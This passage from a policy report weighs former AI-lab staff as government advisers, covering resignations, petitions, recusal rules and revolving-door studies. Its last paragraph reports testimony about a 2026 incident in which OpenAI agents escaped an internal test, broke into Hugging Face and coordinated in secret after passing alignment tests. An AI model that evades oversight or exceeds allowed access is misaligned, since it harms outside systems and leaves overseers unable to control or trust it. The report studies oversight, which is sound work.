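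The 30% is a guess and may be too low, because some worried people also move to a competitor, most obviously Anthropic. Fortune (2025) reported SignalFire's finding that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse, and almost eleven times more likely for DeepMind. Those ratios include people who moved for pay or prospects, as well as people like Jan Leike, who resigned from OpenAI in May 2024 saying that safety had taken a back seat to products, and who now works at Anthropic.

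Rapid hiring also limits how well former employees can represent current staff. According to Zeki, research and engineering headcount has grown by about 152% a year at Anthropic and 97% at OpenAI since 2022. If that growth was steady, the research and engineering staff two years ago was about one-sixth of its present size at Anthropic and a quarter at OpenAI. Even if someone who left then can accurately describe what their colleagues thought, that may not reflect the views of the people who work there now.

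### Who blows the whistle

The rates at which former employees speak out are the most important numbers in the worked example and the hardest to check. Most research on whistleblowers concerns fraud and other lawbreaking in ordinary organisations.

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees revealed about 17% of them, a larger share than either the media or industry regulators. Of the employees whose names became known, 82% said that their employer had dismissed them, pushed them into quitting, or substantially changed their duties. So speaking out can cause an employee to leave. An official who meets a dismissed employee with a complaint shouldn't assume that the dismissal led to the complaint.

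Whistleblowers don't seem to be mostly malcontents either. *Whistleblowing in Organizations* (Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran, 2005) cites earlier research finding that they tend to perform well at work and to hold more senior posts than people who see wrongdoing and keep quiet. Its own analysis, which combined 26 samples covering more than 18,000 people, found that a person's character and circumstances predicted what they said they would do considerably better than what they actually did. Asking lab staff whether they would go public is therefore a poor way to estimate the speaking rates, because many who say yes never would.

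The comparison with AI labs is loose, because fraud is illegal and most of what worries lab staff isn't. A fraud investigator can look for a false entry in the accounts, but a researcher who thinks a lab is moving too fast may have only a judgment to report, and selection matters most for judgments.

### Selection among those who stay

Those who stay are a selected group too, so they are not a neutral standard for judging those who leave. The economist Albert Hirschman explained why in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Members of an organisation that is getting worse can leave (exit) or stay and complain (voice). Loyalty keeps some of them from leaving, which gives complaint a chance to work. The people who care most about quality often leave first, so the organisation loses its most effective potential critics. Hirschman's example was a declining state school, where the parents who care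 most move their children elsewhere and stop pressing the school to improve.

In the worked example, if the lab hired nobody and the departure rates held for three years, 51 of the 100 worried staff and 656 of the other 900 would remain. The worried share would have fallen from 10% to about 7%, although nobody had changed their mind.

Hirschman also saw that people can't fully leave an organisation whose output affects everybody. A parent who moves a child to a private school still lives among people the state school taught badly. A researcher who thinks AI might kill everyone is no safer after resigning, and so may decide to stay and try to influence the lab. Hirschman discussed officials who opposed the Vietnam War but stayed in the Johnson administration because they believed they could do more good inside. Their colleagues got used to their objections and came to discount them.

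A lab's current staff include people who aren't worried, people who are worried and hope to help, and people waiting for their shares to vest, and they can't be told apart by their public silence. Recruitment also affects the mix of views at each lab. Anthropic's founders quit OpenAI to start the company in 2021 (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*), so some of the people who used to dissent within one lab now manage another. At a fast-growing lab, the people it chooses to hire may shape opinion far more than those who leave. By Zeki's count, Anthropic hired 22 researchers and engineers for each one who left in 2025, against 5.7 at OpenAI and 3 at Meta.

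### Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old pretraining researcher, announced his resignation from Anthropic on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and he wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He also said that "the people building AI" sincerely think it "could kill us all" before the decade is out.

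That is a statement about how common a belief is, made by someone who has passed through the first two filters, so on its own it deserves a good deal of caution. It is also vague. Someone who puts the chance at 1% and someone who puts it at 60% both believe that AI "could" kill everyone, and "the people building AI" might mean nearly all of them or only the colleagues Coxon knew.

Most of his three years were at OpenAI. In *I Agree With Jacob*, a post on a personal blog, paddo (2026) says he spent four months at Anthropic but also that he joined in July, which would make it ten weeks at most. Critics say six weeks. He was there at least that long, because he is listed among the Anthropic staff who signed a petition on 28 July, exactly six weeks before he resigned.

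Coxon described the two companies differently in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026). He said that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", whereas Anthropic's understand the risks but are locked in a race because they trust nobody else to behave responsibly. The sweeping claim about the people building AI is hard to reconcile with his remark about OpenAI, the company he knew better.

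The replies made this resignation more informative than most. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* quotes his estimate of the chance as above 10% within the next decade. That decade ends in about 2036, while Coxon's deadline was the end of 2030 at the latest. Someone could accept Hubinger's estimate and still think extinction by 2030 very unlikely, so his reply supports Coxon's fear but not the date. Hubinger added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one.

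Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If he is right, anyone relying on junior leavers would tend to underestimate the worry at the top. But Marks was generalising about colleagues, and he and Hubinger both chose careers in safety. People who take such jobs are likely to be more worried than the engineers who run the data centres, and they probably talk mostly to each other. Their agreement shows that some of Anthropic's senior safety staff seriously fear extinction, but it is much weaker evidence about the views of the thousands of other people who work there.

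There is less evidence from outside the safety teams. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms 'gambling with our lives'* reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had published his own warning shortly before Coxon's posts. He said that the world was unprepared for a rapid rise in AI and that he expected developers to slow down voluntarily. Pachocki is only one person, but he is very senior at OpenAI, whose staff Coxon thought hadn't grasped the stakes.

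Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". In the interview, quoted in Hindustan Times' *Could AI kill humans?*, he declined to give a single probability of things going wrong. He said there was some chance, "but it's not all that high", and that the danger depends on which path the industry takes. He thought the chance was very low on the right path and possibly higher than 10% on the wrong one. He also thought that going too slowly would put the wrong people in charge of the technology. Amodei recalled Coxon calling Anthropic the most responsible player, but Coxon wrote in his first post that neither company was acting responsibly.

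Others were unimpressed, mostly because outsiders could check so little of what the posts said. Ian Krietzberg, a journalist at Puck News, said that Coxon was "not blowing the whistle on either OpenAI or Anthropic" and had revealed no private information about their practices. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz accused Coxon of spreading fear without showing specific instances of negligence. Forlini (2026) quotes both in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* and largely agrees, though she credits Coxon with giving up his Anthropic shares and making it easier for others to speak. The Next Web noted that many serious researchers put the risk far lower than Hubinger does, and some put it at effectively zero.

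The critics were right that Coxon described a climate of opinion and named no test that a lab skipped or warning that a manager ignored, so a regulator had nothing to ask Anthropic for. But they mostly disputed whether the claim was useful, not whether it was true. A regulator who wants to know whether lab staff fear extinction learned something from the exchange, chiefly from Hubinger and Marks, who still worked at Anthropic and gave their names.

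Public attention also favors some departing employees over others. By the blogger paddo's count, Coxon's first post had 169 million views within five days, against about 6 million for Leike's resignation in 2024 and about 1 million for that of Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026 with a similar warning. Paddo attributes the difference to the replies, and observes that nobody senior said Coxon was wrong. That silence is hard to interpret, because employees who thought the fear exaggerated had little to gain from saying so while their chief executive was agreeing with Coxon on television.

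### What staff have signed together

Joint statements avoid some of these problems because people can sign without resigning. Three matter here, and they differ enormously in size.

| Statement | Date | Signatories | Known share of current staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* | June 2024 | 13, of whom 5 were current staff | About 0.5% of OpenAI at most |
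| Letter backing California's SB 1047 | September 2024 | 113 to about 120, current and former | Unknown |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | July 2026 | 1,224 soon after launch | About 4% of three labs |

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* asked companies not to enforce agreements that stop staff criticising them over risk, and to give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with boards and regulators. Eleven of the 13 signatories were current or former employees of OpenAI, and two were current or former employees of Google DeepMind. All four current OpenAI employees signed anonymously, while five of the seven former ones gave their names. OpenAI had about 770 staff in November 2023 and was growing, so the four were at most about one in 200 of its staff. The same share can't be calculated for former employees because nobody knows how many there were.

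Thirteen people can't show what lab staff think in general, but the letter didn't rely on their being representative. It said that confidentiality agreements stopped staff from speaking and that whistleblower law covered illegal acts, not risks that no law yet regulated. A lawyer can check both claims from documents. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* complained that the signatories accused the company of recklessness without giving many details. That is a fair criticism of the accusation, but the letter's explanation was that the agreements forbade staff from giving those details.

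Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) reported that around 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta supported SB 1047, which among other things would have protected employees who spoke up about the risks of AI models. Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* counted 113, of whom 37 worked at companies that opposed the bill (19 at DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 3 at Meta). Signing against an employer's public position is risky, so those 37 signatures are probably stronger evidence of conviction than signatures from employees of a neutral company. There is no count of how many people the organisers asked, so the share of staff who supported the bill is unknown. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, according to a later California State Senate press release.

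The open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, published in July 2026, had a hundred times as many signatures as the first letter. It asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" the development of AI that automates AI research. Andrew Trask divided each company's signatures on the evening of launch by its headcount on LinkedIn, and Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces the results in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. Trask got 546 of 5,567 at Anthropic (9.8%), 350 of 10,473 at OpenAI (3.3%) and 199 of 10,219 at Google and DeepMind (1.9%). Together that is 1,095 of 26,259, or about 4%.

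The percentages are approximate. LinkedIn profiles can be out of date, and the headcounts include recruiters and sales staff, some of whom signed. The Google signatures include people outside DeepMind. The count was taken within a day of launch, so it misses people who signed later, and the total had passed 1,300 by September. Not signing doesn't imply opposition, since some of the other 96% never saw the petition, and others may have agreed with it but disliked the wording or putting their names to anything.

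Signing the petition selects for different people than leaving a lab does, and in some ways for opposite ones. Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the petition's language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the petition, and Amodei signed it himself. Signing was therefore not an act of dissent at either company, and it may have pleased management. Even so, *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) counts 267 anonymous signatories among the first 1,134, based on the public list on launch day, so almost a quarter saw some reason not to sign publicly.

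The signers asked for preparation, not for a slowdown now, and the petition doesn't mention extinction. Its strongest warning is about AI progress accelerating beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, complained that phrases like "emerging risks" could cover both a few new security problems and the end of humanity. thezvi agreed that the ambiguity was deliberate but thought it was the right choice because it let people with very different fears sign. Coxon signed the petition, but a colleague who thinks extinction from AI is absurd and only wants the government to have a plan could have signed it too, so it is weak support for his claim.

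Perhaps the most useful result is that Anthropic's share was three times OpenAI's and five times Google's. This may be because worried people gather at Anthropic or, more simply, because several co-founders signed and employees followed. Either way, it is a reason not to let a former employee of Anthropic or Google speak for "the labs".

Adding the three lists together would overstate the number of people involved, because some people signed more than one. Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders signed both 2024 letters, and Leike and the Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah signed both the SB 1047 letter and *Pacing the Frontier*. Daniel Ziegler signed *A Right to Warn* as a former OpenAI employee, and he appears to be the Daniel M. Ziegler on the 2026 list, who signed as an Anthropic employee. If so, it is correct to count him as a leaver in 2024 and as current staff in 2026.

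### The missing survey

No published survey seems to have asked a random sample of frontier lab staff how worried they are. Reporters often cite a 2022 survey by AI Impacts, a research group, in which the typical machine learning researcher put a 5% chance on AI causing human extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when asked specifically about losing control of advanced systems. Hubinger's estimate is close to the 10% figure. But the respondents worked mostly outside the frontier labs, and only about one in six of the people AI Impacts contacted replied, so the survey has its own selection effect.

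A proper survey wouldn't need to be large. If 300 randomly chosen employees all answered, the result would be within about six percentage points of the truth 95% of the time. In practice, not all of them would answer. Suppose that in the lab from the worked example, where 10% of staff are deeply worried, 75% of the worried employees replied but only 45% of the others did. The survey would then report that about 16% of staff were worried. That is too high, but it would mislead an official far less than the 85% among former employees who speak in public.

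## Shares, grievances and future jobs

Even a former employee whose opinions are typical of their old colleagues may have reasons to slant their advice. They may own shares in the lab, have quarrelled with its managers, draw a salary from a campaign group or hope to work in the industry again. These interests can bias advice in different directions, and one person can have several of them.

| Interest | Likely effect on advice | Where an official could look |
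|---|---|---|
| Shares in a lab | Kinder to that lab, harsher on its rivals | Financial disclosure forms |
| A quarrel with a lab | Harsher on that lab | The timing and terms of the departure |
| Pay from a campaign group | Closer to the group's position | The group's accounts and donors |
| Hope of a job at a lab | Kinder to every lab that might hire | Very little, until the person takes the job |

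Shares in a big lab can give an adviser a reason to recommend strict rules as well as lenient ones. A strict licensing system would cost the big labs money, but it might also keep out smaller competitors, so a shareholder could gain from recommending it. Campaign funding can also bias advisers in either direction. A former lab employee would find it awkward to conclude that the danger from AI is small while working for a group that warns about it, or that the danger is large while working for a group funded by AI investors.

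### Telling bias from error

A biased adviser's statements tend to lean one way, but they can all be correct. Jeffrey Wigand, for example, was largely right about the tobacco company that had dismissed him. An adviser with no stake can still be wrong about most things.

A single document can be enough to show that a statement is wrong, but detecting bias usually takes many statements. Suppose a regulator checks 20 claims by a former employee against a lab's records and finds five mistakes. If each mistake were equally likely to make the lab look better or worse, the chance that all five made it look worse would be about 3%. A three-to-two split would look like ordinary error.

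Outdated knowledge can produce the same lopsided pattern. If the lab improved its testing after she left, all her mistakes would make the lab look worse than it is, even if she bore it no grudge. The regulator could ask someone who left at the same time on good terms the same questions. If both make the same mistakes, outdated knowledge is a better explanation than a grudge.

Officials can also check whether a person's advice changed when their interest did. Emails that a former employee wrote before a quarrel are better evidence than their memories from after it. A biased adviser may say only true things but leave out other relevant facts, so an official should ask a critic what the lab does well and an admirer what it does badly.

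### Giving up money

Anthropic staff must stay six months to keep their shares, and Jacob Coxon told Axios that he left after four. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. If he joined in July, as one account has it, he left about four months too early to keep them. Either way he gave up the shares, though nobody has published what they were worth.

Coxon still has equity in OpenAI, his previous employer. This could give him a motive to criticize Anthropic, since damage to Anthropic alone might help OpenAI, its main rival. But he accused both companies of gambling with people's lives, and a slowdown across the industry would probably make his OpenAI shares less valuable. He was also harsher about OpenAI's staff, who he said had not grasped the stakes, than about Anthropic's, though his shares would give him reason to do the opposite.

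Coxon also said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, and that his worry was about the future. Someone who wanted to hurt the company would probably have left that out.

Giving up money is evidence of sincerity because a pretender loses more by it than a believer does. A person who expects AI to kill everyone within a few years has little use for shares that pay out later, whereas someone who only wants attention loses wealth they expected to use. A pretender might still sometimes accept that loss, because public attention can lead to paid work, and Coxon's first post reached an enormous audience.

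Giving up shares is much weaker evidence that a warning is right than that the witness believes it. Someone who believes AI will kill everyone by 2030 has the same reason to give up the shares whether or not the belief is true. Suppose, for illustration, that an official thinks there is a 60% chance that a witness believes her own warning, and that believers are five times as likely as pretenders to give up their shares. Learning that she gave up her shares raises that chance to about 88%. Suppose also that sincere warnings of this kind prove right half the time and insincere ones a fifth of the time. The chance that her warning is right then rises only from 38% to about 46%. Even if the official were certain she was sincere, the chance would be only 50%.

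Daniel Kokotajlo's case shows that a former employee's independence from a lab does not guarantee accurate forecasts. By his own account, in 2024 he was ready to lose OpenAI shares worth most of his family's wealth rather than sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although OpenAI later said it would not take back vested shares. Events have so far moved more slowly than his scenario *AI 2027* projected.

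The people who give up the most unvested equity may also know the least about the company. Axios noted that other researchers who resigned over safety, particularly from Google, had worked at their companies for years and presumably left after their stock vested. They gave up less than Coxon did but had seen far more of their employers. An official who ranks witnesses by how much they gave up could therefore favor the less informed ones.

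### The removal of Collin Burns

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, formerly of OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead CAISI, and he was out within days.

Mitchell reported in the Daily Signal that a Commerce official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction. A spokesman said Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, would bring "the scientific leadership needed" to keep America ahead in evaluating frontier models. Neither gave a reason for dropping Burns.

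MeriTalk, citing the Washington Post, reports that officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. The government's wording doesn't contradict this, and the two accounts differ mainly on whether Burns had taken up the post. Mitchell's story originally said that he would leave CAISI, and a note at the end records that this wording was changed. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, said that the director "was hired and then fired within days".

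Anthropic was fighting the administration at the time over its refusal to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, declared the company a "supply chain risk to national security", and the dispute went to court. Yet the National Security Agency was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which the company had given to only about 40 organisations. So the government apparently trusted Anthropic's most restricted model for intelligence work but not a former Anthropic researcher to test models.

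There is a reasonable case for caution, because the director of a testing body makes judgments that can help or hurt a handful of companies, and Burns would have come straight from one that was in litigation with his new employer. He had also been at Anthropic for about 16 months, so if Coxon's vesting terms applied to him, he probably owned some of the company. But he lost the job over a possible conflict of interest. Nobody has reported any decision in which he favoured Anthropic, and he had no time to make one.

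Critics have since accused the White House of politicising the centre. Commenting on news that the centre's staff now report informally to a White House office, Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts". The removal of a technical expert over his former employer also fits her complaint. Others in the same story argued that closer ties to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

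The administration doesn't object to every tie with a frontier lab. In March, Mitchell (2026) reported in *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar* that the president's science and technology council would include Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta. Zuckerberg has a far larger stake in a lab than any former researcher, although he would be advising on policy rather than running tests, and one council member has less influence than a director.

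Lab staff considering government work can learn from the case of Burns, who gave up a well-paid post and then lost the public one before he could do anything in it. A cautious successor might ask for the White House's written approval before resigning, or join a nonprofit instead. People at labs on bad terms with the administration have the most to fear, so the leavers who do join CAISI may come disproportionately from labs the administration likes. Political selection would then add to the factors that already make leavers unrepresentative. But this is one case under one administration, and there is no way to tell yet how many people it has put off. Choosing an outsider didn't bring stability either, since Fall, who had no lab background, left after three months.

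### What the conflict-of-interest rules say

American law has an established way of handling someone like Burns, which is recusal. It treats shares and former employers separately.

A criminal statute, section 208 of title 18 in the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, forbids executive-branch employees to take part "personally and substantially" in a particular matter in which they have a financial interest, such as shares. Giving advice counts as taking part. The ban also covers the interests of a spouse, minor child or business partner, and of any organisation with which the employee is negotiating for a job. Under the Office of Government Ethics' *5 C.F.R. Part 2640* (2016), the matter must have a "direct and predictable effect" on the interest. The statute sets no time limit, so the ban lasts as long as the employee keeps the shares.

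The impartiality rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, *Personal and business relationships* (2025), covers former employers even if the employee has no money at stake. It applies to a "particular matter involving specific parties", such as a contract or an investigation. Employees should not take part if one of the parties employed them within the past year and a reasonable person would question their impartiality. In one of the rule's examples, an engineer resigns as vice-president of an electronics company, cuts all financial ties with it and joins the aviation regulator. For one year after resigning, he should not work on a contract on which his old company is a subcontractor.

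The impartiality rule applies only to matters "involving specific parties", so it doesn't cover legislation. For example, a Labor Department employee may help draft a safety law even though it will cost the spouse's employer money. Section 208 doesn't contain the words "involving specific parties", so it can cover more, such as a regulation aimed at a few named labs' products.

An older text of *5 C.F.R. Subpart E—Impartiality in Performing Official Duties* disqualifies an employee for two years if they received an extraordinary severance or other payment from a former employer before entering government, unless the government waives the disqualification. The section on such payments was still in the Code of Federal Regulations in May 2026. A lab that let a departing researcher keep unvested shares could therefore make the researcher less useful to the government.

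Coxon's case shows how the rules combine. If he joined CAISI now, the impartiality rule would normally keep him away from tests of Anthropic's models until September 2027. Section 208 would keep him away from tests of OpenAI's models until he obtained a waiver or sold his OpenAI shares, which is hard to do while a company is private. He could work on general testing methods and on models from Google, Meta or xAI, but not on models from the two companies he knows. Giving up his Anthropic equity would help with section 208 but wouldn't shorten the impartiality rule's one-year restriction, because an employee's reputation for honesty is irrelevant under that rule.

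The rules do little about grievances or campaign funding. Former employees face the same one-year recusal whether they loved the company or hate it, although a grudge may last a decade. The rule lets government employees raise other circumstances that might cast doubt on their impartiality, and a bitter lawsuit would surely qualify. But under a note to the rule, they need not stay out of a matter because of their political, religious or moral views. Someone who came from a campaign group would have to avoid matters in which the group was a party, but this would rarely happen because campaign groups don't submit models for testing.

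None of this applies to a witness at a hearing or to someone at a nonprofit who briefs officials informally, so legislators who want to know about such a person's shares have to ask.

Britain leaves more to each department. Under the Civil Service Management Code, departments must require staff to declare shares and business interests that their official position could help, and to follow instructions about keeping or selling them. The Code doesn't set a standard one-year period during which recruits must stay out of a former employer's affairs. UK AISI could in principle let a recruit from OpenAI work on OpenAI's models quite soon, if managers were satisfied that the conflict was manageable. Britain has more specific rules for officials who leave. Under the Business Appointment Rules, the government can impose a waiting period or a lobbying ban on those who take outside jobs within a set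 period of leaving, which can be up to two years.

### Whether recusal wastes the freshest knowledge

The one-year recusal period in the United States seems badly timed. A former employee's knowledge of a lab is most accurate in the months after leaving, when the government can't use it on matters involving that lab.

The half-lives assumed earlier give a rough idea of the cost. If a kind of knowledge has a half-life of $h$ months, the share of its total lifetime value that falls within the first 12 months is

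$$1 - 2^{-12/h}$$

Knowledge of capabilities has a half-life of three months, so about 94% of it is lost during the wait. The loss is 75% for training recipes, with a half-life of six months, and 29% for organisational habits, with a half-life of 24 months. So the argument is strong for facts about models and methods and much weaker for knowledge of how a lab makes decisions, most of which outlasts the wait.

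The rule covers only matters with specific parties, which limits how much of a recruit's knowledge the government loses. A recruit from Anthropic could spend the first week explaining to colleagues how labs generally do character training or how a test can miss a hidden skill. They could also help draft a disclosure law or test a competitor's model, though the testing would draw more on their skills than on inside facts. But the rule forbids them to judge Anthropic's own submission, where their inside facts would help most.

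The one-year recusal period also starts when someone leaves the lab, regardless of when they join the government. Paul Christiano left OpenAI more than three years before he joined the US AI Safety Institute, so his had long expired. Someone who takes six months off before joining has only six months of recusal left, but by then much of what they knew is out of date. The rule therefore deprives the government of the most useful knowledge when it hires directly from a lab, as it did with Burns. He would normally have had to stay out of matters involving Anthropic until about April 2027, a period that began just as the company was restricting access to Mythos Preview.

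Recusal makes sense soon after an adviser leaves a lab, because their friends may have built the model under test. It may also waste less knowledge than the calculation suggests, since the adviser's confidentiality agreement may forbid them to share the most useful details with colleagues anyway. An adviser's knowledge is most accurate in the first year, but their ties to the lab are also strongest then, so a government can't easily have one without the other.

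Waivers are supposed to handle hard cases. Under the impartiality rule, an agency can let an employee take part in a matter if the government's interest in their participation outweighs the concern about appearances. It may consider how sensitive the matter is, how much discretion the employee would have and how hard it would be to reassign the work. The last factor would often favour a waiver at CAISSI, which has a small budget and few people who have trained frontier models.

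In the rule's examples, a new employee of the Securities and Exchange Commission probably shouldn't investigate insider trading at the brokerage they just left, but might review one of its routine filings. By analogy, an agency might let a former Anthropic researcher help with an ordinary pre-release test but keep them out of an inquiry into a serious incident. Unfortunately, their inside knowledge would probably be more useful in the inquiry.

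Section 208 also allows waivers, but with stricter paperwork. The official who made the appointment can decide in advance and in writing that a financial interest is too small to affect the employee's integrity. For members of advisory committees, the official can certify that the need for their services outweighs the potential conflict. The public can request copies of both. In 2025 the White House gave David Sacks, then its AI adviser, waivers for his interests in cryptocurrency and AI. But an authorisation under the impartiality rule has to be put in writing only if the agency chooses or the employee asks, so an outsider may never learn that a former lab researcher was allowed to test their old lab's model.

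### Evidence from defence appointees and patent examiners

Two sets of economic studies offer evidence on whether movement between industry and government changes what happens to companies. Neither covers AI.

For *The value of the revolving door* (2014), Luechinger and Moser collected the corporate ties of every Senate-confirmed appointee to the US Defense Department in six administrations, and the date each appointment was reported. They then measured abnormal returns, the part of a share's movement that the wider market doesn't explain. When someone from a company received a government post, that company's shares tended to rise. The rise was larger for top posts and for announcements that investors had expected less.

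The researchers found that volatile shares, a few extreme cases and industry-wide news didn't explain the price rises, and placebo events showed no effect. In a summary for general readers, Luechinger and Moser note that earlier findings were mixed. Acemoglu and colleagues (2010) had found large gains for firms connected to Timothy Geithner when the president nominated him as Treasury Secretary, while other work had found that connections didn't matter.

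A company's share price may rise because investors expect an appointee to steer contracts to their old employer, which would be bias. Investors may also expect the appointee to understand the company's products, so that the department stops rejecting good ones out of ignorance, which would be a benefit of hiring insiders. The study can't separate these effects, and defence appointees who left companies on good terms are a poor guide to how an AI researcher who resigned in protest would act.

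The patent study examines behaviour more directly. Examiners at the US Patent and Trademark Office decide whether an application deserves a patent, and many later work for the law firms that file applications. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) compares the decisions of examiners who left with those of colleagues who stayed. According to Boult, a firm of patent attorneys, the study covered over 10,000 examiners and over a million applications, and around 1,000 of the examiners left for law firms.

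Examiners granted significantly more patents to the firms that later hired them. They may have been hoping for a job, or they may have honestly thought highly of a firm's work, and so both approved more of it and wanted to work there. To help distinguish these explanations, Tabakovic and Wollmann looked at other firms near the one that hired the examiner, because an examiner who wanted to live in a certain city might hope to please several firms there. They left out any firm that ever hired the examiner and found that much of the leniency extended to the hiring firm's neighbours, as they explained in a brief for the Cato Institute.

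The effect was strongest in years when firms were hiring examiners and weaker in recessions. This supports the same reading, because an examiner's honest opinion of a firm shouldn't depend on whether it has vacancies. The patents involved also made broader claims, and later patents cited them less, which suggests that the examiners approved weaker applications.

If government testers of AI behave like patent examiners, an adviser who hopes to return to industry will favour every lab that might hire them. Recusal from one former employer wouldn't stop that. Section 208 covers a prospective employer once an employee is negotiating or has an arrangement with it, but the patent examiners were lenient even to firms that never hired them. The comparison is limited because examiners handle many applications alone, whereas AI models are usually tested by teams, whose members could catch a colleague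 who went easy on a model. But the incentive may be stronger in AI, where a few labs dominate the hiring and pay far more than the government does.

### Officials hired by the labs

Labs recruit from government. Dean Ball, a main author of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, agreed to join OpenAI on 6 July 2026 to lead Strategic Futures, a new team that studies the risks of frontier AI, its effects on jobs and relations between labs and governments. *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer* (Dina, 2026) says he would report to the company's chief strategy officer and describes him as a policy operator rather than a researcher. Ball had left the White House about 11 months earlier, in August 2025, according to FedScoop's *Lynne Parker exits White House following publication of AI plan*.

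Anthropic has also hired officials. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, joined the company in 2025, soon after leaving the institute, which had tested Anthropic's models. Her case is closer to that of the patent examiners than Ball's is, because the institute dealt with specific labs, while the Action Plan set policy for all of them.

Nothing in either case shows that the official did a future employer any favours. Companies have ordinary reasons to want people who understand government, and investors seem to value them. Luechinger and Moser (2020) studied all the European Commissioners who served over a 29-year period and found that share prices rose when companies announced hiring former Commissioners. As with the defence appointees, the rise could reflect either access to decision-makers or expertise.

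Researchers could in principle repeat the patent study on AI testers by comparing the findings of testers who later joined labs with those of testers who didn't. They would need many decisions by named individuals, but CAISI had completed only about 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and had published just a handful when it stopped. The share-price method would work only for labs that sell shares to the public. If OpenAI goes ahead with its planned stock-market listing, the change in its share price on the day a former employee takes a government post would show whether investors expect that person to be friendly to the company or critical of it.

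## Former staff compared with current staff and other sources

A former employee's shares or grudges matter less if every other source is worse. Officials can also question current lab staff, hire outside testers, or pass laws that require companies to report. The New York City Council heard from both former researchers and company representatives on 5 October 2026, and its hearing is the closest thing to a direct comparison of former and current staff.

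### The witnesses in New York

All 51 Council members met together for the first time since 2022. *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Council was considering ten bills on AI. The hearing lasted just over ten hours and had 106 speakers, according to BetaNYC's public archive, *NYC Council hearing transcripts*. Press accounts quote only a few minutes of it, so a witness who seems to dodge a question in them may have said more at the hearing.

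Jacob Coxon testified voluntarily and in person. Daniel Kokotajlo and Alex Turner testified by video after the Council subpoenaed them. The subpoenas don't show that they were reluctant, because a subpoena may protect a former employee from the charge of breaking a confidentiality agreement. Turner had left Google DeepMind in June, about four months earlier.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to appear after Council Speaker Julie Menin's office warned that it could subpoena them, according to The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*. The companies picked their own witnesses. Chen (2026) reported in *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* that OpenAI sent Morgan Dwyer, its head of policy development and operations, Google sent Alice Friend, its global director of AI and emerging technology policy, and Meta sent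 Shane Cahill, who directs its policy on AI legislation. Only Anthropic sent someone whose job is testing models. Logan Graham runs its Frontier Red Team, which looks for dangerous capabilities.

SpaceXAI, the maker of the Grok models, sent nobody despite a subpoena, and Menin said she would ask a judge to enforce it. None of the three former researchers had worked there either.

At the hearing, three former researchers spoke for themselves, while the current staff, three policy executives and the head of a testing team, spoke for their employers. The hearing therefore shows how former researchers compare with official representatives, but it provides little evidence of how they compare with ordinary researchers still at a lab.

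### What the former researchers said

Coxon's most useful testimony came from his own recent work. *It’s ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026) reports that he described the last part of his job at Anthropic as an effort to "automate" himself. He added that AI now writes most of the code at the labs and that people "do not check it that carefully anymore". The claim about who writes the code was already public, since Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. A company would be unlikely to announce that its staff check code less carefully, but a regulator could test this by asking how many code changes a person reads before the lab adopts them.

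Kokotajlo argued that labs may not know when their safety work has failed. He compared the field to psychology rather than engineering, because developers train AI systems instead of designing them, and said a fix might turn out to be "duct tape that will fall off later". His example was the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped an internal test and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Those agents had reasonable scores on their alignment tests, he said, yet they coordinated in secret and OpenAI took days to find out.

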